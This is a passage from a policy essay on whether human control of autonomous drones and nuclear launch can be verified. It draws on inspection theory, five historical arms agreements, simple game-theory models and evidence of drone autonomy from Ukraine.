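*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed top level of AI auditing, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deliberate deception. The researchers who proposed it judged it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A nuclear command post would be one of the hardest places to try it.

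### Inspections that help an attacker

States might reject even perfect inspection technology. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms agreements must meet two conditions that are in tension. The inspected state must be open enough for its rival to detect cheating, but not so open that the rival would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement.

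In their model, *τ* is the probability that the monitoring state detects cheating. Greater openness raises *τ*, but may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. Call the lowest acceptable value *τ*<sub>min</sub> and the highest safe value *τ*<sub>max</sub>. If the monitoring state's own satellites and spies cannot reach *τ*<sub>min</sub>, an agreement is possible only when:

*τ*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *τ*<sub>max</sub>

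Suppose Washington needed an 80 percent chance of detecting an automatic launch system in Russia, but any inspection with more than a 20 percent chance of finding one would reveal enough about Russian command posts to make attacking them attractive. Managed access, unlike adding inspectors, could solve this problem if it let inspectors reach 80 percent while learning much less about the posts. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing useful in a war, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

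Iraq in the 1990s is a relevant case for nuclear command. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The security office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors who learned enough about the office to be sure the programmes were over would also have learned how to get past Saddam's security. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

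The same difficulty is more severe for NC3. To rule out an automatic launch, inspectors would need to trace every route by which an order could reach a missile. This would produce a map of the bunkers, cables and antennas that an enemy would have to destroy, jam or hack to prevent retaliation. It might also show how long the leaders need to decide and who takes over if they die. States that fear a decapitating strike have the most reason both to build something like Perimeter and to keep inspectors away from it.

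Inspections can also reveal weakness. In the 1930s the British Admiralty opposed them partly because they would show how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A nuclear state whose backup communications often failed might refuse inspections to hide this, even if it kept every promise about human control. Its rival could not tell whether it was hiding a weakness or a violation.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better analysis makes compliance harder to verify. Its main example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs, but the reasoning also applies to weapons. AI can help inspectors find violations in limited data, but it can also extract secrets from the same data. States must also worry about what future systems will be able to infer from records they hand over now. They respond by sharing less, which leaves more doubt about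 compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

The sealed records have a small leak of this kind, because their time stamps would show anyone who stole the database how often each control station attacked and when it was busiest. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief would get only strings of gibberish, but that is true only of the hashes. A treaty could reduce the leak by sealing the times too and opening them only during an audit.

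Daley would require every monitoring method to pass a test of "filterability". Before agreeing to a method, the inspected state should be able to check what information it collects beyond what is needed to verify compliance, and what happens to the data. This looks achievable for drone records but not for a complete survey of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because inspectors would need to know the routes an order can take, which is the information the state needs to keep secret.

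How much doubt to accept is also a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven, but neither number had a scientific basis. The two countries failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Negotiators on AI could similarly agree on the parts of a rule that they can check and leave out the rest.

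Such judgments can change. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a country sometimes leads rivals who had expected it to deceive them to take a calculated risk on intensive inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. A few years later it and the Soviet Union agreed to narrower inspections, using a sensor at a missile plant that detected banned missiles without revealing the design of the others.

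### Which parts of the rule inspectors could confirm

The table gives a rough judgment for each part of a human-in-the-loop rule, assuming that states agree to the methods above and that the glass boxes work.

| Part of the rule | Best evidence | How well inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A person approved each logged drone attack | Sealed records and random audits | Well, unless the military can falsify the recording |
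| The log includes every attack | Wreckage, witnesses and intelligence | Partly; large-scale cheating is easier to find than a few attacks |
| The person exercised judgment | Review times, images opened and refusals | Poorly, apart from obvious rubber-stamping |
| A drone cannot attack without approval | Checkpoints and chip inspections | Poorly, and only until the next software change |
| People staff the declared nuclear launch posts | Visits and observed exercises | Well on the day of the visit |
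| No automatic route to a nuclear launch exists | A survey of the whole command system | Hardly at all, because states would refuse the survey |
| AI does not distort what leaders see | Access to warning and planning software | Hardly at all with present methods |

Lin is therefore close to right about nuclear command. Inspectors could confirm that a human procedure exists, but not that it is the only one. They could check drones better, because a war produces thousands of attacks to sample and the records lose most of their military value within months. Yet governments have been more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons, where a rival can check very little, than to accept a binding rule for drones.

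## Arms agreements that worked or failed without inspections

States have often made arms agreements that nobody could inspect, and five of them, made between 1925 and 1997, had very different results. The major European armies largely refrained from using gas against each other in the Second World War. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons while expanding a secret programme to make them. In 2025 and 2026, five European states openly left the landmine treaty. These agreements are only a partial guide to human-in-the-loop rules, because they covered kinds of weapons or their use rather than how someone decides to use a weapon.

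### Poison gas, 1925

The parties to the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 promised not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war, but they remained free to develop, produce and stockpile them. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes the treaty as a contract between the states that joined. If one of them used gas, its enemy could reply with gas. The promise did not protect colonies, insurgents or states that had not joined. Many governments stated such limits when they ratified, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that the Soviet Union read the protocol as a ban on first use only.

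The American delegation had first proposed a ban on exporting gas. Countries without a large chemical industry objected that they would then have no gas while their neighbours could make their own. Delegates also could not easily tell a chemical meant for war from one meant for a factory. A ban on use avoided both problems. Other states could also detect violations, since soldiers usually know when an enemy has gassed them.

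Law was probably not the main reason the big armies refrained from using gas against each other in the Second World War. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, yet Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that the Allies would use gas only in retaliation, according to *Holding Their Breath* (EuropeNow, 2024), a review of a history of Allied policy. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) finds that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces.

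The Germans' fear rested partly on a mistake. According to The National Interest's *Chemical Weapons*, they did not know that their nerve gases, such as sarin, were far more effective than Allied weapons such as mustard gas. An accurate inspection of Allied stocks might have made Germany more willing to use its own chemical weapons.

Germany also had practical reasons for restraint. Legro adds that when war began, it could not deliver many of its latest agents. It was winning with conventional weapons and running short of raw materials. Gas dropped ahead of a German advance would have contaminated ground that German infantry had to cross. Historians can't cleanly separate these reasons from the fear of retaliation.

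Italy used gas in Libya and Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, all against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. The Geneva Protocol did not cover Italy's use in Libya, which was an Italian colony, or Japan's use in China, because Japan had not ratified it. But Ethiopia had joined in 1935, and Italy gassed its soldiers anyway. Inspectors would have added little, because the victims already knew they had been gassed.

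States could write a human-control rule for drones in the same way, with each side promising to have a person approve every attack as long as its enemy does. But a drone strike looks the same from the ground whether or not an operator approved it. An army could break the rule without provoking a reply, or drop it because it wrongly suspected the enemy of breaking it. Even with gas, the Allies found it hard to decide what would justify retaliation.

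### Biological weapons, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention goes much further than the Geneva Protocol. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, so one state's breach does not release the others. But the convention provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

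The United States had already given up biological weapons on its own. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, trace President Nixon's decision of November 1969 to a review of their military usefulness. His science advisers concluded that the weapons acted slowly, were unreliable in the field and stored poorly. The National Security Council judged their "military retaliatory value" "not great", and the country had a large nuclear arsenal in any case. From 1971 the government destroyed its stocks and converted the facilities to other work. It invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site, and he accepted.

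Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The United States and the Soviet Union took over the drafting and weakened the British text, apparently because both cared more about the ongoing talks on nuclear missiles. They published identical drafts in August 1971, and states signed the convention in April 1972.

*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that the Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its own programme at that time. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as a cover. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes some forty research and production facilities, with about half the staff developing new weapons and half working on cures and antidotes. A visitor to one of these sites could have seen genuine medical research.

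Outsiders got a hint of the programme in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. Chas (2022) recounts that the full extent of the programme became known only in the 1990s, after two of its senior scientists had defected. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for most of the treaty's existence.

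American openness did not prevent this. A Russian scholar later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances "regardless of what the US did to 'prove it'". An army that assumes its rival is cheating has a motive to cheat too. The two governments also seem to have valued the weapons differently. American officials thought germ weapons were nearly useless and gave them up easily, but they could not infer from this what Soviet officers thought.

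This case should worry anyone who relies on the nuclear pledges. The United States gave up very little by promising not to let a computer decide on a launch, but a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may value an automatic system more. It could hide one behind a launch post with a real crew, much as the genuine vaccine laboratories hid other work.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to what a state gains by cheating. A secret stock of anthrax gave Soviet leaders an extra weapon that they could choose when to use. Leaders who secretly installed an automatic launch system would give up some of that choice and be exposed to the system's errors.

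### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

In August 1991, plotters tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and held him in Crimea for three days. President George H. W. Bush and his advisers worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On 27 September, Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He would do this whether or not the Soviet Union responded, but he invited it to take similar steps.

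Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to take tactical weapons off ships. Both presidents announced further steps for their long-range forces. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin confirmed the Soviet promises on Russia's behalf and expanded them somewhat. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the pledges as politically binding and non-verifiable.

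Pledges made in the presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991-1992 took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest numerical cut in so short a time. That figure covers the whole stockpile, so the pledges account for only part of the cut. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) points out that presidents can make such cuts without asking a legislature, which is useful when the legislature would probably reject a treaty.

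Both sides had good reasons to carry out much of what they promised. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear Tomahawk missiles from its surface ships, and precise conventional weapons had just been effective in the Gulf War. Bush also wanted to save money. Many senior officials in Moscow doubted that the offer was genuine and needed persuading, but the Soviet economy was collapsing. One analysis put the savings from Gorbachev's measures at about 11 billion roubles.

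Other governments could observe only part of this. They could look for the absence of nuclear guards and handling crews on ships, and for changes in how units trained after losing their warheads, but satellites couldn't show warheads being dismantled inside a building. The wording was also open to dispute. Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that Gorbachev promised to destroy only a "portion" of the warheads from air-defence missiles, and that Bush implicitly kept the right to put weapons back on ships in a crisis.

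American officials later questioned whether Russia had completed everything it promised. With no agreed numbers and no inspections, neither government could settle the matter. The two countries never turned the cuts into law, and no treaty limits these weapons today.

The matching statements by Biden and Xi in 2024 resemble the 1991 pledges in form. Some of the 1991 steps also concerned procedure. The United States and the Soviet Union took their heavy bombers off alert, which made a hasty launch harder, and each placed its strategic forces under a single command.

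But the 1991 pledges were hard to reverse and required visible work, while a state without an automatic launch system can promise human control without changing anything. Bidgood and Revill contrast the 1991 pledges with the halt to nuclear testing that Gorbachev declared in 1985. The Reagan administration dismissed the halt as propaganda, partly because some officials believed that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests.

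Bidgood and Revill suggest that pledges of this kind work better once weapons development has levelled off. In 1991 both countries had largely finished modernising their arsenals, whereas armies are still at an early stage in their use of AI.

### Blinding lasers, 1995

The protocol on blinding laser weapons belongs to the CCW, which works by consensus, so any determined opponent could probably have blocked it. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes how it came about from inside the Red Cross delegation. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

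Two portable lasers then made the danger seem real. Norinco, a Chinese company, advertised one at an arms fair in 1995, partly as a way to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy another, mounted on an M16 rifle, that could permanently blind people from up to a kilometre away. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes. In July, 51 members of Congress asked the Pentagon to support a ban, and the Pentagon changed its policy on 1 September. The conference adopted the protocol six weeks later.

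The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but others objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the final text does not provide for inspections, disclosure of stocks or penalties for a breach.

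Range-finders and lasers aimed at optical equipment remain legal, even if they sometimes blind someone. States must take "all feasible precautions" when using them, including training their soldiers. Stop Killer Robots (2014) credits the ban's narrow focus on anti-personnel weapons with making it acceptable to many major military powers.

The negotiators also disagreed over definitions. The American delegation thought a weapon was "specifically designed" to blind if blinding was one of its functions, while France thought blinding had to be its only function. At the Red Cross's urging, they wrote the American meaning into the text, and they finished the main negotiation in four half-day sessions. Russia correctly objects that "human control" has no agreed meaning, but states can settle such questions quickly when they want an agreement.

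The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its device. Armies have not made blinding a normal way of fighting. The law deserves some credit, since two products were close to entering service. But SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that blinding lasers had limited military use, so armies might have lost interest anyway.

Campaigners for rules on autonomous weapons like this precedent because it comes from the same forum and arrived before the weapons had spread. It also shows that pressure at home can change the United States' position within months. But the Pentagon gave up a marginal weapon and kept every laser it valued, whereas it now wants autonomous drones in large numbers. A similar agreement would ban a few types of autonomous weapon that nobody much wants, such as those that their own side cannot switch off, and leave most others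 unrestricted.

Breaches are also easier to recognise with lasers than with autonomous weapons. If soldiers came home with the same retinal burns, doctors could identify the cause. An autonomous drone causes the same wounds as one that a person controls.

### Landmines, 1997

The CCW's member states also tightened its rules on landmines in May 1996, but many governments wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines and negotiated a treaty outside the convention. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It bans the use, production, storage and transfer of mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or coming close. China, Russia and the United States have not joined.

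This treaty is closer to a human-in-the-loop rule than the other four agreements in one respect: the same weapon can be legal or illegal depending on whether a person decides when it fires. A Claymore mine, which fires steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier watches the target and sets it off, but illegal if a tripwire lets the victim set it off. Someone can find and photograph a tripwire, though, while the equivalent in a drone might be a few lines of code.

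For a long time the Mine Ban Treaty seems to have influenced even the United States. According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), American forces used banned mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and the country stopped making new ones. It refrained from transferring them until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine. In December 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth dropped the limits on where American forces may use mines.

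Members began to leave the Ottawa Treaty in December 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal on 27 December, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five border Russia, and all five blamed its war against Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

The war had shown these governments that mines could help stop an offensive. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes the Russian defensive line of 2023, which stretched more than 800 kilometres and included dense minefields. The line played a significant part in stopping the Ukrainian counter-offensive that summer. Russia also has the world's largest stock of anti-personnel mines. By renouncing mines, a small country expecting a Russian invasion would have given up a useful defence that Russia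 kept.

The treaty's exit rules gave the Baltic states, Finland and Poland a reason to leave quickly. A member may leave six months after giving notice, but a member at war has to wait until the war ends. Ukraine, which was at war, could not leave, so it announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Delval and Rogers conclude that the Baltic states, Finland and Poland left while they could still do so lawfully.

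Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll partly to new use and production. Even so, about 160 states remain in the Mine Ban Treaty.

The five governments left because their most dangerous neighbour had never joined. They could withdraw openly instead of cheating in secret, and inspectors could not have kept them in. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put the same states in the same position, and drones may matter even more to their defence than mines do. The notice period would also protect other countries less than it does under the mine treaty. A country that has destroyed its mines needs time to make new ones, but an army could prepare the software for attacks without human approval in advance and install it on the day its withdrawal took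 effect.

### Comparing the agreements with a human-control rule

The last two rows of the table apply the same questions to the rules states are now discussing. The judgments about military value are rough and describe how governments seem to have seen the weapons at the time.

| Agreement | Could others see a breach? | Military value | Could the other side reply in kind? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
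| Poison gas, 1925 | Yes, on the battlefield | Moderate, since gas also hindered the attacker | The major European powers could; Ethiopia could not | Largely held between the major European armies; Italy and Japan used gas elsewhere |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Hardly at all | Low to the United States, apparently higher to the Soviet Union | Not once it had destroyed its stocks | Large secret Soviet breach |
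| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Partly; withdrawal more easily than destruction | Falling on both sides | Yes, by keeping or returning its own | Large cuts, then doubts about Russia |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Often, from eye injuries | Low | Probably, since the devices were portable | No wide use |
| Landmines, 1997 | Usually, after armies lay them | High for states that fear invasion | Only by leaving the treaty first | Most members stayed; five left openly |
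| Human approval of drone attacks | Rarely | High to be free of the rule | Yes, if it noticed the breach | No treaty yet |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Hardly at all | Low for most, higher for a state that fears losing its leaders | Yes, but this would add to the danger for both | Political commitments only |

Five cases that differ in many ways the table leaves out can't prove a general law, but they do count against some simple explanations. Visibility alone did not protect Ethiopia or keep Poland in the landmine treaty. Low military value helped the ban on lasers, but it did not secure the ban on biological weapons, because only one of the two main parties thought those weapons had little value. Legal force also mattered less than one might expect. The 1991 pledges produced large cuts without being legally binding, while the Soviet Union ignored the Biological Weapons Convention,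 which was binding.

Drones, like landmines, have high military value, but breaches of a rule requiring operators to approve drone attacks would be much harder to detect. Such a rule would therefore start from a worse position than any of the five agreements did. Its best precedent is the ban on gas, which fear of retaliation enforced without inspectors. That fear would work here only if armies could tell when the other side had stopped asking its operators for approval. The sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann propose would help them do so.

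The nuclear rule looks better on military value and worse on visibility. It most resembles the ban on biological weapons, except that an automatic launch system endangers the state that builds it. This difference is reassuring only to the extent that leaders see the danger. The Soviet General Staff apparently did when it rejected the fully automatic trigger in the 1980s, while Biopreparat was growing.

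All five agreements refer to something physical, such as a shell, a germ culture or a mine, but a state could break a human-control rule without building, moving or buying anything. Negotiators can reduce this problem by following the example of the tripwire and regulating objects that reveal who makes the decision. They could ban armed drones with no means of receiving a command, or any cable between a warning computer and the launch network. Investigators could then find physical evidence of a violation, though these rules would not catch a change hidden in software.

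## When mutual self-interest can replace inspection

Some rules about human control may hold without inspection, simply because a state has no reason to change its launch software, even secretly, if the change would make the state itself less safe. Governments that are hostile on every other subject can still both lose if one of them fires on a false alarm. The idea goes back to the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. As Jervis recounts in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, they argued in 1961 that arms control begins with "the recognition of the common interest" between potential enemies.

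This common interest does not depend on trust. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, recalls that ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. His modern example was the pause in nuclear testing, which the United States and the Soviet Union had begun without a signed agreement or any right to inspect each other. Schelling thought both had probably kept to it, except perhaps for tests that were easy to disguise, because each expected the other to resume testing if it did so first. Such restraint can work, but only while it suits both sides. This pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks.

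### Three games

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to keep people in control of a weapon or to automate it. The numbers below rate the outcomes for one side, where higher is better, and the other side faces the same choice. The numbers are illustrative, but changing how they rank the outcomes is enough to produce three very different situations.

| My choice, rival's choice | Harmony | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
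|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, keep | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Keep, automate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Automate, keep | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Automate, automate | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In Harmony, each side does better by keeping people in control, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival also keeps people in control, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival automates. Neither side needs to inspect the other, because neither would change its choice after learning what the other had done.

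The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters will eat well if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run after a rabbit. In the case of automation, both sides like mutual human control best, but a side that keeps people in control while its rival automates gets the worst result. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps people in control, then human control is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Human control is the better choice only if *p* is more than one half. Two governments that want restraint can therefore both automate because each suspects the other will.

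Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that inspection can help in a Stag Hunt because each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. Inspection changes what a government believes about its rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, adds that verification leaves the payoffs unchanged. Anything else that raises *p*, the probability a government assigns to its rival cooperating, above one half would have the same effect.

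In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a government gets a higher payoff by automating whatever its rival does: 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival automates. Both sides therefore automate and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back. Reassurance doesn't help in a single round, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would get its highest payoff by automating.

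### How much detection restraint needs

Rivals usually meet more than once, so they can punish cheating. Suppose they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each promises to keep people in control until it catches the other automating, and then to automate permanently.

A cheat gains 1 in the round in which it cheats. If the rival catches it, it loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 4. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. All those later losses are then worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. If the rival catches cheating with probability *q* in each round, restraint pays when *q* times that loss is at least 1:

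*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/(2*d*)

At *d* = 0.9, a detection chance of about 6 percent per round is enough. Inspectors would not have to be good, because a small chance of losing a long and valuable relationship outweighs a small gain. At *d* = 0.3, the formula gives a required chance above 100 percent, so even certain detection would not be enough. A government can have a low *d* because it is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. In a crisis that might end in its destruction, it has little reason to protect the arrangement for later.

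The rival may also accuse an honest government by mistake. This weakens restraint because a government that expects the arrangement to end anyway has less to lose by cheating. Each percentage point added to the chance of a false accusation per round raises the required chance of detection by 1.5 points.

| Weight on the next round (*d*) | Detection needed with no false accusations | Detection needed if 5% of honest rounds bring a false accusation |
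|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 58% |
| 0.3 | Impossible | Impossible |

The required chance of detection also depends on how much a government gains by cheating. For a government with *d* = 0.9, it would be 17 percent if cheating gained 3 instead of 1, and about 1 percent if cheating gained only 0.2.

Late detection is another problem. At *d* = 0.9, a government that is sure to be caught will still cheat if it can do so for more than ten rounds before its rival responds. If a round is a month, an audit that unseals attack records after six months could still deter cheating, but one that took a year could not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also focuses on time, in a model of an American-Chinese pause in developing advanced AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster the weaker side could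 catch up by cheating. In the model's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start but under six after two years, and from month 19 neither side can rely on the agreement. The inputs are assumptions, but with weapons too, a government needs to learn of a breach while it can still respond.

An army could make its drones autonomous in a day by changing their software. Its enemy could respond just as quickly if it had already tested an autonomous mode of its own and kept it switched off. That readiness would strengthen deterrence, but it would also mean that either army could fully automate with a single order.

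### Why nuclear launch usually resembles Harmony

A rival's automatic launch system is no reason for a state to build its own. Such a system could start a nuclear war through its own error, whether or not the rival knew about it. If both states had one, an error in either system could also set off the other.

An automatic launch trigger gives a government more certainty that it will retaliate after a surprise attack, which might deter such an attack. The trigger makes sense only if it prevents more wars than it starts. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, and the trigger would deter one such attack in ten. It would then prevent a war about once in 10,000 years, so it must add less than one mistaken launch in that time. Engineers could not show that by testing.

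Chris McGuire's argument on ChinaTalk against automating the American launch decision fits this calculation. He described the drawback of leaving the first decision to the president as "a very stressful few minutes". But the United States has missile submarines at sea, and a country with a few missiles close to an enemy border might judge the benefit of automation differently.

Not everyone would agree that self-interest can replace inspection for nuclear weapons. Amadae, a critic of nuclear game theory, writes that Schelling modelled the nuclear standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma. But even if states face that dilemma over how many weapons to build, each may still be safer with a person in charge of its own launch orders.

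### How fear of losing the leadership changes the game

The calculation above depends heavily on the chance of attack. Leaders who believe that the enemy has a 1 in 10 chance of striking this year, and that an automatic trigger would discourage half of such attacks, expect the trigger to prevent a war once in 20 years. To them, a system that launches by mistake once in a century seems to reduce the overall risk of war. Soviet leaders had similar fears when they built Perimeter.

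Such fears can turn Harmony into a Stag Hunt. Suppose leaders think that an enemy with automated forces could strike faster than they could give an order. Being the only side that waits for a human decision then falls in value from 2 to 1, making it the worst outcome. Automation by both sides rises from 1 to 2, because each at least expects to be able to retaliate. Each government now needs to know what its rival is doing, even though the software and its error rate have not changed.

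The worse it would be for a government to keep people in control when its rival does not, the more confident it will want to be that the rival is doing the same. If the payoff from that outcome is 1, a 50 percent chance is enough. If the payoff is −7, the government needs a 90 percent chance. Jervis concludes that the fear of being exploited drives rivals apart more than anything else, and that states able to survive a surprise attack can wait and see.

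A Prisoner's Dilemma could follow if leaders also saw an advantage in being the only side with an automatic system. They might want to frighten the enemy by announcing that they could not stop retaliation. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation may serve this purpose, whether or not its officers would obey it. The tactic resembles throwing away the steering wheel in a game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly doing this, but if both drivers do it, they crash.

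New technology could make these fears more reasonable. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that swarms of reconnaissance drones, with software to combine radar, satellite and other data, could find the mobile missile launchers that some countries rely on to survive a first strike. A country that lost confidence in its launchers might put more warheads on missiles it could fire on warning of an attack. A person would still order that launch, but would have only minutes to decide and a strong reason not to wait. McGuire has the same worry about submarines. He doubts that navies can keep hiding ships hundreds of feet long from sensors whose data AI can sift, and would not bet on it even for the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, his colleague in that discussion, does not think navies are close to losing that ability, but says even a 10 percent increase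 in risk could change how the United States deploys its forces.

The battlefield and nuclear rules are therefore connected. An army that develops autonomous drones to hunt tanks may unintentionally convince its rival that the drones could also hunt missile launchers. The same Arms Control Association paper adds that a drone seen near nuclear forces in a crisis, or one that damaged a launcher by accident, could look like the start of an attack.

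If fear is what prevents cooperation in the Harmony game, governments can reduce that fear without inspecting anyone. Some American analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles in hardened silos, because a country whose weapons can survive an attack has less reason to launch them quickly. Reliable communications and a clear line of succession would also reduce the pressure to rush a launch. Schelling wanted the United States to build forces that were conspicuously good at waiting out a crisis and not especially good at attacking first, since each side is tempted to copy a rival that prepares to strike quickly.

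Governments do not always want their rivals to feel this safe. Vaddi says that the United States prefers other countries to have forces that can survive a first strike, but that in a nuclear war it would want to find and destroy those forces. He therefore doubts that it would promise not to hunt submarines.

### What autonomy has gained in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of what an army gives up by keeping people in control of non-nuclear weapons. Jammers cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, reports that drones that navigate by themselves hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, and other drones 10 to 20 percent. With self-navigating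 drones, Ukrainian forces could destroy a target using one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

The two sets of figures roughly agree. At a 15 percent success rate, an army needs about seven drones for each hit, and at 75 percent it needs between one and two. Training time also fell from many hours of flying to a day or less. Manufacturers have an interest in reporting high success rates, and a "hit" in these accounts can mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. Still, the reported gain is so large that there would be an improvement even if the figures were considerably exaggerated.

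This gain comes from autonomous flight, however, not from letting software choose whom to attack. CSIS found that people still decided whether to engage. A pilot who picks out a tank and then lets the drone fly the last kilometre alone has approved the specific target, so a human remains in the loop. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) described the same division of work in June 2026. People flew the drones most of the way, and neural networks recognised the object and steered the last stretch. Valle thinks full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

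Dropping human approval gives an army an added advantage when the link fails before anyone has found a target, or when there are more drones than people to supervise them. In November 2026, Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, imposed speed restrictions that disrupted the Ukrainian crews who relied on it to hunt Russian attack drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that after three days every mission using the service had reportedly failed. An interceptor that could find an incoming drone by itself would have been unaffected. A treaty could allow for such interceptors, much as the Pentagon's rules allow for a ship's guns, because the drones they target have no one on board.

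Russia has gone further, at least in its designs. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in January's *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian drones can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2025 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. This does not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

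Armies have ways other than autonomy to counter jamming. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot block. Russian guided bombs also became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers credit better satellite-navigation equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026).

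### Why battlefield weapons resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma

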